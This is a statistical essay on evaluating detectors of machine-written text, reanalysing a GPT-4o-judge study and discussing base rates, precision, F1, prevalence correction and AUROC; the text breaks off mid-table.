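### Accuracy below 50%

A judge guessing at random would get at most 33 or at least 67 podcast pairs right in about 0.09% of tests. Chance is unlikely to explain the 33% accuracy, even after accounting for it being the lowest of the 24 genre accuracies in the table.

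A position preference can't explain the 33% score either. Because Abbas randomised the order, a judge that always answered "A" would be no more likely than a coin flip to score that low. If the judge had gone by position on as many as 66 of the 100 pairs and got half of those right, it would have had to get all of the other 34 wrong to score 33%. The judge must therefore be responding to a real difference between the texts, but attributing the machine text's characteristics to a human author. This would make sense if GPT-4o associated human authorship with fluent, well-organised writing, since an automatic transcript of someone talking is neither fluent nor well organised.

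Reversing every answer would turn 33% accuracy into 67%. That would be legitimate on new podcasts if the rule were fixed in advance, but an editor with a text of unknown origin would first have to know that it belonged to a genre where the judge is wrong more often than right.

The judge's 50% on podcasts continued by Llama is harder to interpret. It could have got this score by guessing, by always choosing the same position, or by recognising a real difference in every pair but interpreting it correctly in only half of them. Swapping the order within each pair would distinguish the last case from the other two, and counting how often the judge answered "A" would reveal a strong position preference. Abbas published the code and data, so other researchers could run both checks.

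As Abbas argues, 50% accuracy is a clear reference point when the classes are equal in size, but it shows that the judge had no useful information only if the set of pairs is uniform. An average over several genres can be close to 50% because the judge performed at chance on every genre, or because it was very accurate on some and consistently wrong on others.

### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

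Both judges saw the same pairs, so comparing their confidence intervals would waste information. Some pairs are easy for both judges or hard for both, and these don't help to decide which judge is better. For this reason, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between two systems question by question. Abbas used McNemar's test, the standard method for doing this with right-or-wrong answers.

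The test uses only the *discordant* pairs, those that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the embeddings got right, *c* the number that only the GPT-4o judge got right, and *n* their total. If the judges were equally accurate, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin toss. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one:

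*p* = 2 × Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.5ⁿ, summed from *k* = 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and the 2 allows for either judge being better. If *b* and *c* are equal, *p* is 1.

Podcasts continued by GPT-4o are the simplest example. The embeddings got all 100 pairs right and the judge got 33 right, so the other 67 pairs are discordant and all favour the embeddings. With *b* = 67 and *c* = 0, the sum has one term, and *p* = 2 × 0.5⁶⁷, or about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is the value Abbas reports.

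In most genres the accuracies give only the difference between *b* and *c*, but that difference and the exact *p*-value together determine both. For scripts continued by GPT-4o, the embeddings got 27 more pairs right. A split of 27 to 0 would give a *p*-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and 28 to 1 would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The reported value is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, which only a split of 29 to 2 gives.

A *p*-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, and a large *p*-value doesn't establish that two judges are equal. On all 600 Llama pairs, the judge was ahead by 4.2 points with a *p*-value of 0.08, which Abbas correctly describes as not significant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 points in the embeddings' favour to 8.6 in the judge's favour. The data are therefore much more compatible with an eight-point lead for the judge than with a two-point lead for the embeddings.

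McNemar's test can also check how much the overall result depends on the podcasts. Over all 600 pairs with GPT-4o text, the discordant pairs split 166 to 83 in the embeddings' favour, and *p* is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Without the podcasts they split 99 to 83, and *p* is about 0.27, so the other five genres provide no good evidence that either judge is better on average.

### Correcting for 14 comparisons

For each generator, Abbas ran one McNemar test per genre and one overall, 14 in total. If the judges were equally accurate in every comparison and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

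*Holm's method* controls this risk even when the tests overlap. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/14, the second with 0.05/13, and so on. It stops at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as not significant.

| Comparison | Only embeddings right | Only judge right | *p* | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
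| Spoken, GPT-4o text | 67 | 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0036 |
| Spoken, Llama text | 50 | 0 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0038 |
| Fiction, Llama text | 0 | 33 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0042 |
| All genres, GPT-4o text | 166 | 83 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0045 |
| TV and film, GPT-4o text | 29 | 2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0050 |
| Academic, Llama text | 6 | 38 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0056 |
| Fiction, GPT-4o text | 3 | 29 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0063 |
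| News, GPT-4o text | 27 | 10 | 0.0076 | 0.0071 |
| Academic, GPT-4o text | 12 | 30 | 0.0079 | 0.0083 |
| Blogs, GPT-4o text | 28 | 12 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Blogs, Llama text | 5 | 15 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| All genres, Llama text | 82 | 107 | 0.081 | 0.017 |
| TV and film, Llama text | 8 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.025 |
| News, Llama text | 13 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The first seven results remain significant. The result for news with GPT-4o text narrowly misses its threshold, which ends the procedure, so the result for academic prose with GPT-4o text isn't significant either, even though its *p*-value is below its own threshold. Four of the 11 results that Abbas marks as significant are no longer significant.

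The two narrow failures depend on which version of McNemar's test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact version is too cautious. With up to 100 pairs, it gave false alarms in fewer than 4% of cases, often far fewer, when the target was 5%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. On Abbas's data, it lowers the p-value for news to 0.0051 and for academic writing to 0.0054. Both results then pass Holm's method, but the two blog results still fail.

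Holm's method is also strict, because it limits the chance of even one false positive. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, and would keep all of the 11 except the one for blogs with Llama text. So the judge's advantage on academic prose is probably real for GPT-4o text too, especially as the judge led by 32 points on the same prompts with Llama text. The evidence about blogs is weaker, because the results for the two generators point in opposite directions and neither is strong.

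A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairings of the models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Abbas used one wording of the request to GPT-4o throughout. If the study had tried several wordings and reported the best, the correction would have had to cover those too. Abbas lists the lack of experiments with other wordings as a limitation, along with the fixed length of the texts and the use of a single embedding.

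### Why 1,200 pairs are not 1,200 independent tests

The two pairs built from one text share a prompt and a human continuation. If the author changes style after the first 500 words, the human continuation will be less similar to the prompt in both pairs, and the embeddings could easily get both wrong. The second pair therefore provides less information than a pair from a new text would.

Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors for data like this. They start from the ordinary standard error and add a term for how strongly answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large. The effect is smaller for groups of two. If ρ is the correlation between the two answers about a text, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + ρ), an increase of at most 41%.

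Treating pairs from the same text as independent can change the conclusion. Over all 1,200 pairs, the style embeddings score 81.0% and GPT-4o scores 76.2%. Only the embeddings are right on 248 pairs, and only GPT-4o is right on 190. If all pairs are treated as independent, the *p*-value is about 0.006. If the difference between the two methods were always the same for both pairs from a text, *p* would be about 0.05. The true value is between these two as long as the correlation within texts is positive.

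Abbas avoided the problem by testing each generator separately, so no McNemar test includes the same human text twice. But the results for the two generators are still not independent. The embeddings scored 100% on both the GPT-4o and Llama podcasts, but both sets involve the same 100 people speaking, and whatever makes those transcripts easy to match would help both times. Other groupings could also matter, such as several episodes of one podcast or several chapters by one novelist.

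### Competing explanations

Abbas concludes that embeddings are good at recognising the structure of speech and dialogue, and that the GPT-4o judge relies more on content and coherence. The results by genre fit this explanation, but the judge answered only with a letter, with no reasons, and the study did not vary anything that would test the explanation.

Formatting could account for the embeddings' perfect score on podcasts. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022), which introduced the encoder, sorted 14,756 Reddit posts into seven clusters by their style vectors. In one cluster, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the others. In another, 72% contained line breaks, compared with 22%. Other clusters differed in capitalisation or the type of apostrophe. A podcast prompt and its human continuation come from the same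 transcript and probably share all these habits, while a generator may use its own. The encoder might therefore match them by formatting alone, without recognising anything about speech. In the paper's Reddit tests, the encoder identified the post by the same author only 68% of the time when the alternative came from the same conversation, which makes 200 correct answers out of 200 look suspicious.

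But human and machine continuations also differ in style. Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models keep to a dense, noun-heavy style even when asked to continue informal speech. That should make the machine continuation easy to spot in a podcast and hard to spot among academic papers, as the embeddings' scores also suggest. Rerunning the embeddings with all texts in the same format would help to separate the effect of style from that of formatting. If accuracy on podcasts stayed near 100%, formatting would not be needed to explain it.

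The 55% on academic prose means that the human continuation was closer to the prompt in 55 of every 100 pairs. It doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama write papers like people, because authors don't always stay close to their own openings. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on grammatical features to distinguish human text from that of one model at a time, and typically reached 93% to 98% accuracy across all genres combined. Unlike the embeddings, those classifiers had labelled examples to learn from, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that similarity to the prompt misses much of the available evidence.

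For fiction, Abbas suggests GPT-4o is good at assessing narrative coherence. But it may instead have relied on memorised Project Gutenberg books or on their old-fashioned style. Testing it on unpublished fiction would be the most direct check. Coherence would also be a less likely explanation if GPT-4o did just as well without the prompt.

The judge, GPT-4o, did worse on its own text than on Llama's in every genre, by between 4 and 26 points, while the embeddings' overall accuracy barely changed. Abbas suggests that GPT-4o tends to mistake its own writing for a person's. Llama's text may instead have contained easier clues, such as its occasional openings that announce a continuation. If those openings were still in Abbas's pairs, a judge that reads the words could use them, while a style embedding might not. Removing them would test this second explanation. Testing whether GPT-4o has particular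 trouble with its own writing would also require a second judge, ideally Llama. Abbas's explanation would be much stronger if each model did worse on its own text, but if both did worse on GPT-4o's, that text was probably just more convincing. Abbas acknowledges that using a single judge, and no reasoning models, limits the study.

### What the study establishes

Neither judge was better in general on these texts. With both generators, the embeddings were clearly more accurate on podcasts and GPT-4o was clearly more accurate on fiction, and no reasonable correction changes that. The study also shows that a judge can be 96% accurate in one genre and worse than chance in another, with the same generator and the same request. GPT-4o is a model from 2024, and newer judges are considerably more accurate, but even in 2024 the overall figure of 67.7% would have been a poor guide to its accuracy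 in any particular genre.

Abbas proposes combining the two methods, and the discordant pairs indicate how much that could gain. At least one judge was right on 572 of the 600 pairs with GPT-4o text, or 95%. A real system could not count on reaching this, since it would have to know which judge to believe on each pair. Even two judges guessing independently at random would have at least one right answer in 75% of pairs. A simpler rule, using whichever judge did better in each genre, would have scored 88.8% on GPT-4o text, compared with 81.5% for the embeddings alone. The 88.8% is somewhat optimistic because the same pairs were used to choose the rule and to score it, so it would need to be confirmed on new pairs.

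## What accuracy shows with equal classes and what changes when machine text is rare

In a single-text test, unlike a paired one, the rate of mistaking human text for machine text and the rate of mistaking machine text for human text can vary separately, so two detectors with the same accuracy can make very different mixes of errors.

Let π be the *base rate*, the share of machine texts among all the texts being judged. The detector is right about a share TPR of the machine texts and a share 1 − FPR of the human ones, so:

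Accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

With equal classes π is one half, and this becomes the familiar average of TPR and 1 − FPR. Rearranged, that average is ½ + (TPR − FPR)/2, so it depends only on the gap between the two rates. Any detector with a gap of 80 percentage points is 90% accurate:

| Detector | TPR | FPR | Accuracy with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 1% | (81 + 99)/2 = 90% |
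| B | 90% | 10% | (90 + 90)/2 = 90% |
| C | 99% | 19% | (99 + 81)/2 = 90% |

Out of 100 human writers, A wrongly flags 1 as a machine, B 10 and C 19. A, B and C could be different programs, or one program with three thresholds.

*GigaCheck* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2024) measures the share of correct answers separately for human and machine texts and reports the mean of the two as "average recall". This equals the accuracy the detector would have with equal classes, even if the test set contains unequal numbers of human and machine texts. The detector scored 0.96 on MAGE, a large collection of texts from many sources. That score alone is compatible with any false positive rate (FPR) from 0% to 8%.

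### The highest accuracy any judge can reach

Equal classes remove any reward for always giving the more common answer. They also give a clear meaning to the highest possible accuracy, which depends on how much human and machine writing overlap.

The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For any set of texts, we can compare the probability that a machine text falls in the set with the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if people and the model write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

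A judge of single texts also defines a set, namely the texts it flags. The chance that a machine text falls in that set is the TPR, and the chance that a human text does is the FPR. As *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains, the TPR can therefore exceed the FPR by at most TV. The best possible judge reaches this limit:

Best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

The small example below uses the words after "So long and thanks for". The machine probabilities come from the textbook, and the human ones are invented, assuming that people tend to remember the Douglas Adams title.

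| Next word | Human | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 70% | 44% | 26 points |
| "the" | 15% | 33% | 18 points |
| "your" | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| "that" | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, or 52/2 = 26 points. The best judge who sees only this one word calls "all" human and the other three words machine-written, which gives a TPR of 56%, an FPR of 30% and an accuracy of 63%, or ½ + 0.26/2. Seeing two such independent choices would raise the best possible accuracy only to 65%, but a 500-word passage contains hundreds of choices.

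Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, states the same result as a minimum error of ½(1 − TV), and stresses that a better algorithm can't lower it. Giving the judge more text can't lower the accuracy ceiling and may raise it, but the error may not approach zero. Schnell also points out that there is no single distribution of human writing or of machine writing. Each ceiling applies to particular writers, a particular model and a particular way of using it.

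A judge's measured accuracy gives a lower limit for TV, which can't be calculated directly because nobody knows the true probabilities of whole texts. Apart from sampling error, 90% accuracy means that TV is at least 0.8 on those texts. An accuracy of 52% means only that TV is at least 0.04, and a better judge might still separate the texts easily.

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) turned this idea into a measure of how well a model writes. Its score, HUSE, is twice the error of a classifier that approximates the best possible judge. HUSE runs from 0, when the model's text is completely distinguishable from human text, to 1, when it is indistinguishable. For each sentence, the classifier uses how typical 20 crowdworkers thought it was and how probable it was under the generator. Single sentences from a language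 model scored 0.86, which corresponds to 43% error, or 57% accuracy.

The generators are now very old, but one result is still a useful warning about weak judges. When a summarisation model ran at a temperature of 0.7, using only crowdworkers' ratings to tell its headlines from human ones gave an error of 46%, close to guessing. Adding the generator's probabilities reduced the error to 13%. The model's headlines looked fine to people, but it almost never produced some of the less predictable headlines that people wrote, such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office".

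### When 5% of the texts are machine-written

Suppose an editor receives 10,000 stories and a machine wrote 500 of them. The three detectors no longer have the same accuracy:

| Detector | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 405 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 81% | 98.1% |
| B | 450 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 32% | 90.0% |
| C | 495 of 500 | 1,805 of 9,500 | 22% | 81.9% |
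| Flags nothing | 0 of 500 | 0 of 9,500 | – | 95.0% |

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. It is four in five for A and just over one in five for C, so most of the writers C flags did not use a machine.

Accuracy is now a poor guide to whether a detector is useful, because flagging nothing scores higher than both B and C. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five public detectors, all trained on English, on passages in Kazakh. One of them, HC3 RoBERTa, flagged 0.0% of both the human and the machine passages. If 5% of the passages were machine-written, its accuracy would be 95%, the highest of the five. With equal classes, its accuracy would be 50%, which much better reflects its failure to detect machine text.

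The highest possible accuracy also changes. When 5% of texts are machine-written, there are 19 human texts for every machine one, so a judge maximising accuracy should flag a text only if the machine is more than 19 times as likely as a person to produce it. In the example above, the ratio is highest for "the", at 2.2, so the most accurate judge would flag nothing.

### Precision at other base rates

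The general formula divides the correct flags by all flags:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

| Share of machine texts | Precision of A | Precision of B | Precision of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 8% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 32% | 22% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 37% |
| 20% | 95% | 69% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 84% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

If 5% of texts are machine-written, the odds that a random text is machine-written are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, which is 81 for A, 9 for B and 5.2 for C. After a flag from A the odds are 81 to 19, so A's precision is 81%. The three detectors can have the same accuracy but very different precision because accuracy with equal classes depends on the difference between TPR and FPR, while precision depends on their ratio.

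A detector with high balanced accuracy can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags when machine text is rare. One of Ozaman's detectors, trained on Kazakh, caught all the test passages from models whose output it had trained on and flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold. It would be 96% accurate with equal classes, but if 5% of submissions were machine-written, only 41% of its flags would be correct. The public detectors did far worse. Ozaman calculates that at the same base rate, 93% of Fakespot's flags and 97% of TMR's would be on human-written text. TMR flagged human passages more often than machine ones, so a flag from it was evidence that a person wrote the text.

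Companies advertise much higher accuracy for their detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several such figures, including 99.39% from an evaluation by GPTZero, one of these companies. If that evaluation used equal numbers of human and machine texts, the FPR could be anything up to 1.2%. In a set of essays where 1% were machine-written, precision could then be as low as 45%. GPTZero elsewhere reported an average accuracy of 99.76% with an FPR of 0.08%. The FPR is much more useful than the accuracy. If it held for the same set of essays, more than 90% of flags would be correct, provided the detector caught at least three-quarters of the machine-written ones.

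The base rate also affects how to read a score that looks like a probability. Schnell imagines an instructor whose detector labels an essay "98% AI-generated". That number may not be a probability. If it is one, and it was correct for a collection with equal classes, the odds that the essay was machine-written would be 49 to 1 in that collection. If 5% of the instructor's essays are machine-written, the odds fall to 49 to 19, or a probability of 72%. If 1% are, they fall to 49 to 99, or 33%.

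### F1 and the choice of class

Many papers report *F1* in place of accuracy or beside it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, which researchers often call recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so a detector gets no credit for correctly leaving human texts unflagged. This helps when machine text is rare, because a detector that flags nothing can't get a high F1. On the editor's 10,000 stories, A scores 0.81, B 0.47 and C 0.35, the same order as their precision.

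When machine text dominates the test set, F1 becomes misleading. A judge that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π):

| Judge | F1 at 5% machine text | F1 at 50% | F1 at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Flags everything | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

At 90% machine text, flagging everything beats both A and B, and the three detectors rank in the reverse of their order at 5%. Benchmarks can easily have this imbalance, since a researcher can run ten generators on each human text. In Loth and colleagues' study of news fragments, about 98% of which were machine-written, flagging everything would have had an F1 of 0.99.

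F1 also depends on whether human or machine text is the target class. Tolstykh and colleagues report both versions for a collection of tweets, 0.944 for human and 0.942 for machine. For another benchmark, TuringBench, they report only the machine version. Three older detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on one part of it. If half the texts in that part were machine-written, flagging every text as machine-written would have scored 0.67. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base rate and which class is the target.

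### Estimating how much of a collection is machine-written

An editor rarely knows the base rate. But if the TPR and FPR are known, the share of texts that a detector flags is enough to estimate it. The flagged share *q* includes both correct and false flags:

*q* = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives:

π = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. On the editor's stories, A flags 5% of the texts, B 14% and C 23%, but the correction turns each figure into 5%. For B, the calculation is (14 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 5%. If B had flagged 10%, the estimate would be zero, because B flags 10% of human-written texts.

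If B flags less than 10%, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different task, sets negative estimates to zero.

Estimating the true share of machine text from the share a detector flags involves dividing by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. This division multiplies any error in the flagged share by 1.25 at 90% balanced accuracy and by 10 at 55%.

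When the true share is low, errors in the FPR matter much more than errors in the TPR. Suppose B has flagged 14% of a collection:

| TPR used | FPR used | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 9% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 12% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 14% | 0% |

A ten-point error in the TPR moves the estimate by less than one point, but a two-point error in the FPR roughly halves it. An FPR measured on a small validation sample can easily be off by more than two points. If B wrongly flagged 10 of 100 human texts, the 95% Wilson interval for its FPR is 5.5% to 17.4%, and the estimated share could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. With 1,000 false flags in 10,000 human texts, the range for the estimated share narrows to 4.3% to 5.7%. The study of AI reviewers accounts for this uncertainty by drawing the TPR and FPR at random 10,000 times, with a spread based on the size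 of its validation sample, and repeating the correction each time.

A larger problem is that the FPR may differ between the validation texts and the collection. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, using an open detector with its threshold set to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. Pages from before 2022 predate ChatGPT, so people must have written almost all of them, yet the detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false flags clustered by website, so page templates may have triggered many of them. With the benchmark's 1% FPR and a TPR of 72.5%, the formula would put the machine-written share of those bilingual pages at 38%.

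Visokay and colleagues avoided this by measuring the FPR on the old pages themselves, separately for different kinds of page. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The TPR mattered too, because the share was no longer low. Their detector's TPR on fully machine-written English text was 90% with benchmark texts resembling its training data and 72.5% without them. Using the higher figure would have understated the share by about 20%.

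The FPR correction is almost unnecessary when a detector's FPR is low enough. In the same study, Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged only two of 20,100 old web pages, but it was too expensive for Visokay and colleagues to run on everything.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found a similar difference between two types of scientific paper. They used a method that estimates the share of machine text in a collection from its adjectives. For computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, the method estimated a share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. Correcting both groups with the lower figure would have added a false gap of about 11 points between them. They corrected each group with its own figure and estimated that 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers were machine-written in 2025.

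These estimates assume that the method misses no machine text and that its false positive rate stayed the same after 2022. Pangram's detector, which flagged none of the older papers that Elazar and Antoniak tested, gave 43.3% and 23.3% for 2025. Both methods show that review papers contain more machine text and that the share is rising, but their estimates of the amount differ considerably.

The TPR is usually harder to establish than the FPR because texts from before ChatGPT provide plenty of human writing, but nobody has a list of which recent texts a machine wrote. For this reason, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) doesn't estimate how many machine-written essays its detectors missed. It found that the FPR depends heavily on what counts as a flag. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepting its less confident verdicts raised the FPR about tenfold.

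Another approach estimates the share of machine text without classifying individual texts. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) compares word frequencies in scientific abstracts with those expected from earlier trends. Suppose models use "furthermore" three times as often as people do, and the word is now 1.2 times as common as expected. The machine share would then be (1.2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 10%. Geng and colleagues fit many words at once because a single word could become more common for other reasons. But the result depends on which models and instructions they assume people used. Newer models rarely use "delve", for instance, so an estimate based on that word would miss their text.

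### The parliamentary texts

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) searched for machine writing in written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish Parliament. They took 1,400 human texts in each language from before 2022 and used language models to summarise them and to write new texts from the summaries. They split the human and machine texts into paragraphs and, for each language, trained a classifier that adds up weights for words and pairs of words.

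On held-out paragraphs, the classifiers performed well:

| Language | Accuracy | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 0.940 | 6.2% |
| Swedish | 97.2% | 0.969 | 4.3% |

If the F1 scores were calculated with machine text as the positive class, these figures imply a TPR of about 97% in English and 99% in Swedish, with machine text making up 40% to 44% of the test sets.

Suvanto and colleagues then applied the classifiers to whole texts from 2021 onwards. The share flagged in the UK rose from 0.13% in 2021 to 2.1% in 2026, and in Sweden from 0.03% in the 2021–22 session to 6.5% in 2025–26. The 6.2% FPR from the test doesn't apply to whole texts, which give the classifier more evidence than the single paragraphs used in the test. Correcting the 2026 UK figure with it would give an estimate of zero, since 2.1% is below 6.2%. Before ChatGPT, the classifier wrongly flagged only one whole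 text in each country, which in the UK was about one in 770, or 0.13%.

Those older texts also let us estimate the minimum share of flags that are correct. False positives can't exceed the FPR as a share of all texts, so if a share *q* of texts is flagged, at least 1 − FPR/*q* of the flags are correct, whatever the TPR. For whole UK statements in 2026, this minimum is 1 − 0.13/2.12, or 94%. In 2025 only 0.23% were flagged, so the minimum falls to 43%. Both estimates are very rough because the FPR is based on one false positive. The 2026 figure also covers only the period to 29 April and is probably based on fewer than ten flagged statements.

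A person may use a model for only part of a text, so Suvanto and colleagues also counted a text as flagged if the classifier flagged at least one of its paragraphs. This gives the classifier more chances to flag a human text wrongly. If each human paragraph has an independent 6.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, the classifier will flag 40% of human statements with eight paragraphs (1 − 0.938⁸). The researchers therefore ignored paragraphs on which the classifier was less confident. With this rule, they flagged 2.35% of UK statements from 2021.

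They reported the flagged shares without correcting them. The table below corrects the UK figures assuming a TPR of 100%, which gives the lowest possible estimate. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly all the flags from that year should be false too, and we can estimate the FPR from either year.

| Year | Statements with a flagged paragraph | Minimum share, using the 2021 FPR | Minimum share, using the 2022 FPR |
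|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.35% | 0% | 0% |
| 2022 | 3.51% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 2023 | 4.44% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 6.09% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 2025 | 8.09% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| 2026 | 15.45% | 13.4% | 12.4% |

The two FPRs differ by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with about 770 statements a year. Yet this difference halves the estimate for 2023, though it hardly affects the one for 2026. The increase over time is more reliable than the level in any one year, because a constant FPR cancels out when one year is subtracted from another.

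Suvanto and colleagues conclude that undisclosed use of language models is growing quickly, and the figures support this. They accurately report that over 15% of UK texts contain at least one paragraph flagged as AI-generated, but about 13% is a better minimum estimate of actual use. The same correction lowers Sweden's figure from 9.4% to 8.5%.

The study can't establish which parliament uses language models more. Counting flagged paragraphs puts the UK ahead, but classifying whole texts puts Sweden ahead by a factor of three. Correcting for false positives doesn't change either ranking. Choosing between them would require the true positive rate for whole and partly machine-written texts in each language, which the test on single paragraphs doesn't provide.

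### When equal classes are the right choice

Researchers who compare detection methods still have good reason to use equal classes. The base rate depends on the collection someone wants to check, and it may be 1% for one editor and 40% for another, so no single benchmark can match them all. Equal classes provide a fixed reference point, and anyone who knows the TPR and FPR can calculate the precision for their own base rate.

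Equal classes also give a more precise estimate of the TPR when the number of texts is limited. In a test of 1,000 texts with 5% machine writing, only 50 would be available for measuring the TPR, and a result of 90% would have a standard error of 4.2 points. With equal classes, there would be 500 machine texts and the standard error would be 1.3 points.

This is a sound argument for building balanced test sets, but it supports ranking detectors by accuracy only in some cases. If one detector has a higher TPR and a lower FPR than another, it is better at every base rate, and accuracy on equal classes will rank the two correctly. If each is better on only one of these rates, the ranking can change with the base rate. A fourth detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 17% would have a balanced accuracy of 91%, one point ahead of A. On the editor's stories, it would be 84% accurate, while A would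 be 98% accurate.

Balanced accuracy also implies a judgment about how serious each kind of error is. Replacing A with C on those 10,000 stories would catch 90 more machine texts and falsely accuse 1,710 more people, yet the two detectors have the same balanced accuracy. Ranking detectors by balanced accuracy at that base rate therefore means counting 19 false accusations as no worse than one missed machine text, and few editors would agree with that.

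A researcher who wants to know how closely a generator's prose resembles human writing is interested in how much the two kinds of text overlap. Accuracy on equal classes measures how well a given judge can separate them. For this purpose, the base rate of machine text and the harm an accusation could do don't matter.

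## Setting a threshold and measuring rare false accusations

Detectors A, B and C all have a balanced accuracy of 90%, but they wrongly flag 1%, 10% and 19% of human texts respectively. Their results could be three points on one ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold falls. Someone has to pick a point on the curve before a program can classify any story.

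### What AUROC averages over

AUROC, the area under this curve, is the equally weighted average of the TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. An editor who will accuse at most 1% of human writers can use only the leftmost hundredth of the curve, which contributes at most 0.01 to AUROC.

Suppose a detector gives 1% of human texts a higher score than any machine text, and ranks all the others correctly. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it can't catch any machine text without also flagging those human texts. Another detector scores 60% of machine texts above every human text and ranks the rest against human texts no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, yet it can catch 60% of machine texts with no false accusations.

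*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) found less extreme versions of this in real detectors. The researchers tested seven detectors on seven tasks, such as answering questions and writing abstracts, with machine text from four generators. On one task, a detector had an AUROC of 0.89 but caught fewer than 20% of machine texts at an FPR of 1%. Over the whole dataset, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.84 and LogRank, a simpler likelihood method, had 0.78. At an FPR of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 49% of machine texts and LogRank caught 9%.

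Tufts and colleagues also measured how closely AUROC correlated with the TPR at each FPR. The correlation was highest at FPRs between 40% and 60%, and lower, at about 0.75, towards the ends of the curve. They therefore argue that the standard measure should be the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1%, because false accusations can do serious harm in universities and the media. They still report AUROC alongside it.

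This argument seems right for accusations. But 1% is a convention, and at that rate the editor with 10,000 stories would still falsely accuse 95 people. The measure also describes the curve more than any threshold an editor could use. Researchers usually calculate it by finding the score that 1% of the human test texts exceed, whereas an editor has to set the threshold before seeing the stories.

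### TOCSIN's three results

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MGTEVAL*, ran 26 detectors on one test set, half of it by people and half by a small model, Qwen3-4B. Four of the detectors had nearly the same AUROC:

| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
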